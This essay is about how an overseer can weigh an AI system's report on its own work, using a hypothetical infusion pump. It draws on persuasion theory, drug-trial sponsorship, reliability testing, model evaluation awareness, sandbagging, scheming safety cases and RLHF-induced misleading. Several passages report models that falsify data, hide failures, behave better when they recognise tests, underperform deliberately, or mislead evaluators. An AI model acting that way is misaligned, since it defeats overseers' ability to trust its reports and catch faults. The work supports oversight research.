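Asking for three passes helps if the number of attempts stays at 20, because a faulty alarm then succeeds only about 8% of the time. With 60 attempts the figure is back to 58%. A human tester would get tired or run out of budget, but sixty more runs of a software test may cost an AI system a few minutes. (The sums assume that luck on one run is independent of luck on the next. A fault that makes the test fail every time can't slip through in this way.)

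### Choosing the test

A reporter who must disclose every result can still choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides how to investigate and must by law report the full outcome. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both start out believing there is a 30% chance of guilt, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%.

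Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an imperfect investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She makes no mistake in her reasoning, and she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

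The judge has also gained nothing from the investigation, which benefited only the prosecutor. She is now wrong about 30 innocent defendants, and she would have been wrong about the same number if she had acquitted everybody, because 30 were guilty.

If the same numbers applied to pumps, an AI system could get 60% of designs approved when only 30% were safe. It would use a test that every safe pump passes and three in seven unsafe ones also pass, perhaps with salt water at a moderate flow rate. The overseer can protect herself by raising her bar, the probability of safety she requires before approving a design. The largest share of designs the system can get approved is the prior divided by the bar, which is 30/50 with the numbers from the court case. With a prior of 70% and a bar of 95%, it is about 74%, barely more than the share of designs that are safe.

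The overseer's bar for approval protects her only if she knows how often an unsafe pump would pass the test. Suppose she starts out 30% confident that a pump is safe, and safe pumps always pass. If she thinks one unsafe pump in ten would pass, but three in seven actually would, a pass will make her 81% confident that the pump is safe when she should be only 50% confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver knows the test exactly, and that the sender can't distort or conceal the result.

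*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the second assumption by giving the interested party some chance of replacing the official result with a message of its choice. In the example with a 30% prior and a 50% bar, suppose that a tampered result is always a "pass". Once the chance of tampering exceeds three in seven, no test can justify approval, because even a perfect test leaves too many false passes. A system's ability to rewrite its own logs therefore weakens the case for its design when that design is sound, so a developer who wants good designs approved has a reason to remove that ability.

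### A single check

An overseer can usually check some things herself, but not everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, ask how a listener should use one check when the speaker wants her to agree whatever the truth is. In their main example, the listener should agree to a request if two qualities, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1. For the pump, these could be scores for flow accuracy and alarm reliability.

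If the overseer ignores the system and always checks flow, her best rule is to approve at 0.5 or above, which gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. She does better if she lets the system choose which quality she checks and approves only if that quality scores at least two-thirds. Her error rate then falls to one in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. The system's choice is informative because it will choose the stronger quality, and the higher threshold allows for that.

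In other cases the listener should choose at random which claim to check. Suppose a request should be granted if at least two of three qualities are good, and each quality is as likely to be good as bad. The speaker names two that he says are good, and the listener checks one of them at random and grants the request if it is good. She is wrong 3 times in 16, while the best rule without chance is wrong 4 times in 16. A speaker with only one good quality has to bluff about the second one he names, and he can't know which of the two she will check.

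An overseer who can check only one quality risks error under any rule. Suppose a pump needs both a good flow rate and a good alarm, and compare a pump that has both with one that has only the flow rate and one that has only the alarm. If the overseer's rule approves the good pump after checking one quality, the speaker can get a pump with only that quality approved by making the same claims. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the overseer's chances of error on the three pumps add up to at least 1. They assume that the speaker knows the truth and that a check settles the point for good, but an hour-long laboratory check of flow accuracy is less conclusive.

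### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies pay for trials of their own products, and researchers have compared those trials with independent ones for decades. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that Andreas Lundh and colleagues published in 2017, draws on 75 such papers. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results that favoured the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. If half of independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results.

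Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsored trials were better at *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug. But the comparison can't show that sponsorship caused the gap, because companies may pay for trials of drugs that are better, or test their drugs against weaker rivals.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole data set, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Most of the effect came from leaving unfavourable trials unpublished, and it shrank once medical journals began to require researchers to register trials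 in advance. Oostrom found little sign that sponsors had designed their trials differently.

That fits the theory closely. Registration tells readers how many trials a company started, which is N in Milgrom's model, and gives them reason to be suspicious when a registered trial goes unreported. It is less clear that readers are as sceptical as the buyers in these models. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors discount sponsored trials, but estimates that a proper discount would be associated with 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs, so regulators may not be discounting enough.

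Other research makes the picture less certain. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding in general. In trials at high risk of funder influence, however, the results exaggerated the benefit of treatment by about 12%. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a larger, ongoing project with a database of 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the database suggests an exaggeration of around 10%.

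These percentages don't contradict Oostrom's 49%, which uses a different measure and covers only antidepressants and antipsychotics. If the 2023 finding holds up, an overseer should worry more about who controlled a test than about who paid for it. An AI system that writes the design, picks the tests, runs them and summarises the results has more control than most drug companies, and works under far fewer outside rules.

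Asking the people involved doesn't reliably reveal what they left out. The James Lind Library describes a study that compared 274 trial protocols, filed with a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s, with the reports that followed. Statistically significant harms were less likely to be published. The investigators denied suppressing data, despite clear evidence that they had.

### Where machines depart from the theory

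In all these models, the listener knows what the speaker wants. A prosecutor wants convictions and a salesman wants sales, but nobody can infer an AI system's interest from its job. Training may have encouraged favourable verdicts in one kind of task and accurate ones in another. In Apollo's labelling test, GPT-5.6 Sol often falsified data and its successor almost never did, though both had the same job. An overseer who treated the successor's claims like a hostile salesman's would discard a lot of good information.

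Most of these models also assume that the speaker knows the truth, but a machine may not. Anthropic thinks its early AI models often misreported because they hadn't noticed a problem. Silence from such an AI model is weak evidence of a fault. A sincere "all tests passed" is also less reassuring from one that overlooks failures, since it would write the same about a broken pump.

The assumption that speakers can't lie fails most easily. Grossman could point to fraud law and to buyers who would count the apples they bought. An AI system faces no lawsuit, and if it controls the logs, nobody can check its reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats disclosure, where lying is impossible, and cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as two ends of a continuum. A machine's position on it depends on whether training punished false reports and on how much of the record the machine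 can't alter. Spot checks and penalties can move it towards honest disclosure.

The listener in these models is also an ideal reasoner who knows every possible state of the world and how probable each report would be in each state. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Bayesian persuasion*, applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI. Its author, an economist, expects that listing every possible state would be practically impossible in most cases. For the pump, the list would have to include faults nobody has thought of. If the system knows of a kind of fault the overseer has never imagined, it can choose a test that misses it, and her Bayesian estimate of the pump's safety will be too high.

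Testers can give a model the same job ten thousand times, each time with no memory of the last, and count how often it hides a failure, which they couldn't do with a human expert. Apollo ran tests of this kind with OpenAI's models. The overseer can then measure the likelihood ratio instead of guessing it, provided that the model behaves in real work as it does in tests. That is doubtful for models that often suspect they are being tested.

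### Admissions against interest

An unfavourable report from an interested party usually deserves more weight than a favourable one. When the system that passes 95% of safe designs and 80% of unsafe ones reported a pass, the head of safety's confidence that the design was safe rose only from 70% to 73%. A failure report should instead lower her confidence to 37%, because the system fails 5% of safe designs and 20% of unsafe ones. If it failed only one safe design in a thousand, but still 20% of unsafe ones, a failure report should lower her confidence to about 1%.

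Under Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule, the listener accepts an admission without checking it and saves her one check for a claim that needs it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's court, the judge is certain of innocence whenever she acquits, because the prosecutor has no reason to choose an investigation that sometimes clears the guilty. For the same reason, a reader learns more per trial from the two Wyeth-funded trials in which Effexor failed to beat Prozac than from the twelve in which it won.

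An admission is strong evidence of the fault it describes, but it may not be evidence that the rest of the report is honest, because a system could admit a small fault to win trust. Suppose a system reports that a pump's display sometimes flickers and that its alarm passed every test. The head of safety thinks the system is equally likely to be candid or a flatterer. In her experience, candid systems admit a small flaw in 60% of reports and flatterers in 10%, so the admission raises her belief that this system is candid from 50% to 86%. But if she trusts such reports more, flatterers can learn, through training or planning, to admit small flaws just as often as candid systems do. Her belief should then stay at 50%, and the admission gives her no evidence about the alarm.

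An admission is a good sign of candour only if the system risks losing something that a flatterer would be unwilling to give up. Admitting that a pump has a flickering display risks almost nothing, because the pump will get approval anyway, but admitting an intermittent alarm fault probably means losing the approval. Rewards in training complicate this, because a system that earns points for each fault it admits is no longer speaking against its interest. It may list trivial or imaginary faults, so the overseer should ask how often it reports faults in sound designs. The rewards may still be worth having if they also bring real faults to light.

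The overseer also has to know which verdict would benefit the reporter. If a firm asks a model to assess its replacement, and the model has learned to prefer staying in use, then "unsafe" would be the self-serving answer and a favourable report would go against the model's interest. Sometimes a report both harms and serves the same party. Claude's published criticisms of Anthropic's safety reports, for example, embarrass the company but may earn it a reputation for openness.

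## If the tests were run, do they show that the design is safe?

Suppose the report on the infusion pump is true and complete. The AI system chose 300 test infusions to match the way hospitals use the pump, ran them on the final version of the code, and saw no failures. The head of safety still has to work out how often the pump might fail on a ward.

If the pump fails in a share p of infusions, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is

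(1 − p)ⁿ

A pump that fails once in a hundred infusions (p = 1%) would complete 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time, and a worse pump would do so less often. The 300 runs therefore support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Medical researchers use this *rule of three* for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who pool medical studies, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

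"Below 1%" is a weak assurance for a pump. A hospital that gives 500 infusions a day could have nearly five failures a day and still be within the limit. Stricter limits take far more testing:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time on one pump, at an hour a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
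| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the system then repairs the fault, the code has changed, so strictly speaking the test count restarts at zero.

The rule also requires the runs to be representative of real use, and even representative runs can miss a rare hazard. Suppose the tube kinks in one infusion in 500 and the alarm never sounds when it does. There is a 55% chance that 300 representative runs include no kinks. The head of safety would do better to ask for 300 runs with a kinked tube. If the alarm sounds every time, she can conclude that it fails in fewer than 1% of kinks, so the tube kinks without an alarm in fewer than one infusion in 50,000. But this works only for hazards that someone has thought of and whose frequency she knows.

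### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago, because some safety-critical aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a claim. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, an engineer running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

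They also considered whether engineers could test a program, repair each fault as it appears, and project the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

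Fast computers can shorten testing when a system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testers can't try them much faster than they would arrive in flight.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They examined testing, projected improvement, backup systems and good engineering practice, and found that even combined, these often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Society could use such a system with limited confidence, do without it, or openly accept a looser requirement, which would be a political decision about acceptable risk.

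In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought the basic message of their earlier paper still held. Simulation had made very long test campaigns practical, but this moved the doubt to the test equipment and to the program that judges whether each result is correct. An AI system might run three million simulated infusions overnight. If it also wrote the simulator, and the simulated fluid flows freely through a kinked tube, every run could pass and the real pump could still be dangerous.

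Ordinary testing provides little evidence about rare faults. A pump with a fault that appears once in a million infusions has a 99.97% chance of passing 300 runs, and a perfect pump has a 100% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.0003, so the clean record should hardly change the overseer's mind about that fault. Her confidence has to come mostly from other evidence, such as a simple design, a long record in service, or a formal proof that the code meets its specification.

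### Designs that recognise the test

The statistics so far assume that a design behaves the same way in tests as in use, which was not true of some diesel cars Volkswagen sold. Their engine software looked for signs of an official emissions test, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. It ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

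The laboratory readings were accurate, and the cars would have passed any number of further laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

Volkswagen's software did this because people designed it to. A language model may behave differently in tests without anyone planning it, because anything in its input can affect its output, including clues that a situation is artificial. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, points out that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

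The UK AI Security Institute gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 a mixture of real deployment data and synthetic copies of the same tasks. Anthropic reports that the model, when asked, told them apart with 79% accuracy. Claude Mythos Preview also scored 79%, and Opus 4.7 scored 68%. The early version of Opus 4.8 also reliably distinguished the institute's safety tests from real use.

Anthropic found something similar in its automated audit, in which one AI model plays the user and invents the tools' responses for another. Opus 4.8 easily recognised these fully simulated sessions as less realistic than real ones. It had more trouble distinguishing real sessions from those that consisted mostly of a real record and ran commands in a working sandbox. Anthropic calls the first result concerning because it put far more effort into making the full simulations realistic than most alignment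 tests receive. These simulations are also its best tool for predicting what a model would do in many high-stakes situations.

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 270 out of 300. Only the other 30 give evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises all 300, the tests set no upper limit. Tests of dangerous situations may also be the easiest to recognise, since a chance to sabotage a company's safety research seldom comes up in ordinary office work.

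However, 79% accuracy isn't enough to hide a simple strategy of behaving well only in tests. If the model errs equally often on real and synthetic sessions, it mistakes about one synthetic session in five for a real one. If those errors are also independent, a model that misbehaved whenever it thought a session was real would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 20 synthetic sessions undetected. A model that misbehaved only when it was almost certain the session was real could get through many more.

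#### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic also tried to weaken the model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal state. As a model processes text, this state is a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for a prompt about an AI undergoing testing and for a matching prompt about an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two recordings roughly represents the idea of a test, and subtracting some of it while the model works should make that idea less active. They did this in 200 simulated scenarios with three such differences, which represented testing, monitoring, and behaving differently when observed.

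Anthropic describes the resulting changes in behaviour as "modest" in one part of the system card and as "moderate increases" in misaligned behaviour in another. The model deceived users more, cooperated more with misuse, and left out more important information. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare. In the scenarios that changed most, the model often identified a problem while reasoning, then went ahead anyway or didn't mention it in its answer. Anthropic tentatively concludes that knowing it is being tested may make the model slightly more honest and thorough, so an overseer should expect reports from real work to be somewhat less candid than the tests suggest.

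Some of this effect may come from damage to the model. When the researchers subtracted unrelated signatures, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it, misaligned behaviour also rose, though by less. Every subtraction lowered the quality of the model's output.

Anthropic still takes some reassurance from the experiment. If Opus 4.8 behaved well only because it recognised tests, suppressing that recognition should have changed its behaviour drastically, but the change was not drastic. This is good evidence if the subtraction removed the awareness, which is hard to confirm. Anthropic adds that the model compared sessions for realism only when asked, which is different from concluding mid-task that the task is fake. Its closer study of Mythos Preview also found no hidden reasoning about evaluation in most interactions.

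But hidden reasoning of this kind does occur. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions and applied it to tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's training. In about 5% of them, the tool detected thoughts of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned, though Anthropic doesn't yet trust the tool to give precise rates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a different language model, warns that a model's silence about being tested is not evidence that it is unaware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in each of the six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested.

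#### Which way the error runs

Early evidence suggests that newer models respond more strongly to signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

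A safety test can also make the opposite error and make models look less safe than they are in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points.

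The models' behavior depended heavily on what they thought was being tested. They respected the warnings 61.3% of the time in runs where they correctly identified the test's purpose, but only 22.8% of the time in runs where they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. This may be because ignoring a sudden warning is sensible if it might be a trick. An overseer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every good score.

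Tests of dangerous skills have a further weakness, because a low score is the reassuring result. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that a model could *sandbag* such tests, or deliberately underperform, to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

### A safety case that outsiders read

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case based on low scores. It argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers don't intend. The argument has two premises:

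1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as its results on tests of them show.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and nobody has to determine the model's goals. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, a team of six outsiders, spent about four person-months examining the argument with methods from older safety-critical industries.

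The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the first premise and found cases of great harm done without stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

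The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm that the reviewers adopted. But the CrowdStrike case is a serious problem for DeepMind's premise, because a deliberate fault that looked like an ordinary mistake could get past the same controls, and a model would need to get only one such change through. DeepMind had supported the premise by claiming that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph asserting that such oversight had worked in the past.

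For the second premise, the reviewers described the likelihood ratio of the test results in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. The tests also did not show what the model could do with different tools or a longer memory.

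Several basic terms in DeepMind's safety case were unclear. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition before they could assess the claim. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve, but DeepMind did not specify what would make the argument invalid. It listed weaknesses in the argument but neither estimated how much risk they left nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

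Barrett and colleagues also praised the safety case's clear structure, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to make those tests public. They found it more open about its possible flaws than most published justifications for releasing a model, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release.

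Their findings show that capable people can leave large gaps in reasoning they publish in good faith, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. Similar gaps in an AI system's argument for its own design would therefore be poor evidence of deceit, though the overseer would have just as much reason to withhold approval.

### Claims too vague to verify

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks that most safety claims aren't yet ready for this kind of review. She worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. No company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions.

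Evidence could contradict the claim that the pump delivers an overdose in fewer than one infusion in a million, even if testing alone could never confirm it. But the claim that "the risk of losing control is very low" doesn't specify which events would count, over what period, or how to measure the risk. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved the model or only taught it to do well on those tests.

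She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence before anyone focuses on verifying claims. Investigators would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for many ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, scientists who gain less from fast progress could join the debate, and the public could spot an investigator who was too friendly to the company.

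The DeepMind review supports part of her argument, because the reviewers had to define the harm themselves. But it also suggests that a structured claim is useful before the evidence is complete. DeepMind had stated its first premise clearly enough for outsiders to look for counterexamples, and by looking, they learned which evidence was missing.

Cotra accepts that investigators will have to withhold some material to protect companies' secrets, and METR published neither its prompts nor its code from the Hugging Face investigation. Readers still have to trust that the investigators aren't lying, but she doesn't want them to rely on the investigators' scientific judgement. She thinks anyone who reads METR's report carefully can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

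## Can people judge a persuasive report on work they could not do themselves?

METR wrote its report to inform readers and gained nothing from a particular verdict. But the system that designed the infusion pump also wrote the report on it, and may argue better than anyone at the firm. Its writing may persuade the head of safety whatever the facts are, and even if it doesn't, she may lack the skill to find a flaw.

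### What makes an AI system persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults hold text conversations with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by an average of 8.3 points compared with a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a widespread worry, added less than half a point.

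The team then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. About 81% were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when it was told to lead with information, and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, compared with an average of under six claims and 16% wrong.

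The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose with the number of claims, and making more claims may simply have led to more errors. If so, a convincing report full of mistakes is weak evidence that its author set out to deceive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 members of the public. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters'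 results. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to replies of about 50 words, with a minute and a half between them, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

An overseer could adopt that restriction by limiting the length of the argument in a safety report. She shouldn't limit the test records that come with it, since the system could then use the limit to justify leaving out failures.

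Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this fading offers little protection when a single approval puts a pump on the ward. The AI also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

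Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, and nobody in these studies had a professional duty to be right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning questions with correct answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, which could be right or wrong.

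Across four experiments, feedback helped people tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. The head of safety gets little feedback of this kind. If she approves a pump with a rare fault, she may not learn of the fault until years later, or nobody may ever trace the harm to the pump.

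In the last conversation of the first experiment, the assistant always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 76/82, or about 0.93, and the difference from 1 could easily be chance. So for these students, being convinced was not evidence that the assistant was right. However, they were discussing the questions they had felt least sure of, and someone who knows pumps well should do better.

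The researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead. When asked why it had so often been wrong, the students thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

### Training on approval

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. Ordinary training on people's choices between answers, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), might produce the same skill without that instruction. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

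After the training, the models were hardly more likely to be correct, but evaluators accepted far more of their wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, and by 18 percentage points in programming. The programming result is uncomfortably similar to the pump case. A pilot had shown that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote, and its code became harder to read.

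Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the site ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious bugs in the story task. The code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and in those cases it could only learn to sound right. The program that scored its answers was never given the story. When they fixed these faults in one version of the task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

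The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. In a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. The post includes a reply from Wen's team, who point out that real people can't check a long document in a few minutes either.

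The critics accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. Their rerun suggests that a model will learn to give correct answers if it can find them and the grader can see enough to reward them. The head of safety should therefore ask how much of the work the graders could see during the training of the system that wrote her report.

### The explanation beside the code

A coding agent usually hands over its changes with a written account of what they do and why. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) traced how the changes and the account pass through review at an imaginary AI company. One of their methods, the *functional resonance analysis method*, is used to find ways that ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident even though no single part has failed.

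They call one such pattern "rationale-anchored review", in which the reviewer reads the agent's explanation before the code or alongside it. The explanation shapes what she expects, so she confirms that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. They say this happens to careful reviewers too, so they don't attribute it to haste.

Suppose the reviewer reads in the explanation that the pump's software takes two readings from the pressure sensor before sounding the alarm, to prevent false alarms. She looks for two readings, finds them and moves on. If she had started with the code, she might have asked how much drug the motor pushes out between the two readings.

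Other safeguards may not make up for this. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitors that examine an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may come after the reviewer has approved the change. Over months, the agent's own tests and documentation also become part of what reviewers treat as normal.

All this comes from public documents. The team observed no reviewers, and they say only developers have the data to show how strong the anchoring is. Still, the precaution takes little effort. A reviewer can read the code and write down what it appears to do before opening the explanation.

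### What a good explanation can do for the truth

Explanations also help people judge what is true. A good one directs the reader to the lines of code that matter and states assumptions she can test. Without one, the head of safety would have only thousands of lines of code to go on. And if true claims have more and better evidence behind them, a skilful explainer should help a true claim more than a false one.

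In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a model without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size between the two effects was not significant. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than those against.

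But the truth had some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting point. In another experiment, the researchers told a standard model to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments for a conspiracy then raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect, while its arguments against one worked roughly as well as before.

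Explanation can therefore favour the truth if the explainer has to keep to true statements. The remaining 4.6-point effect is still worrying, because only about 6% of the claims in those conversations were clearly false. The model probably achieved much of that effect by picking true facts that suited its case.

Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the correct answer gave the assistant an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their own answer. This may mean that a good explanation helps most when the reader already knows enough to hold a firm view, and the overseer of an advanced design often won't know that much.

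### Is checking easier than making?

People can judge work they couldn't have done themselves if checking it is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is far easier in nearly every field of research and development. People could therefore assess an AI system's contributions to alignment research that they would never have thought of themselves.

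Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, also argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and reviewing a scientific paper takes far less time than writing it. Leike's plan depends on this, because people would train AI systems to do alignment research by evaluating what the systems produced.

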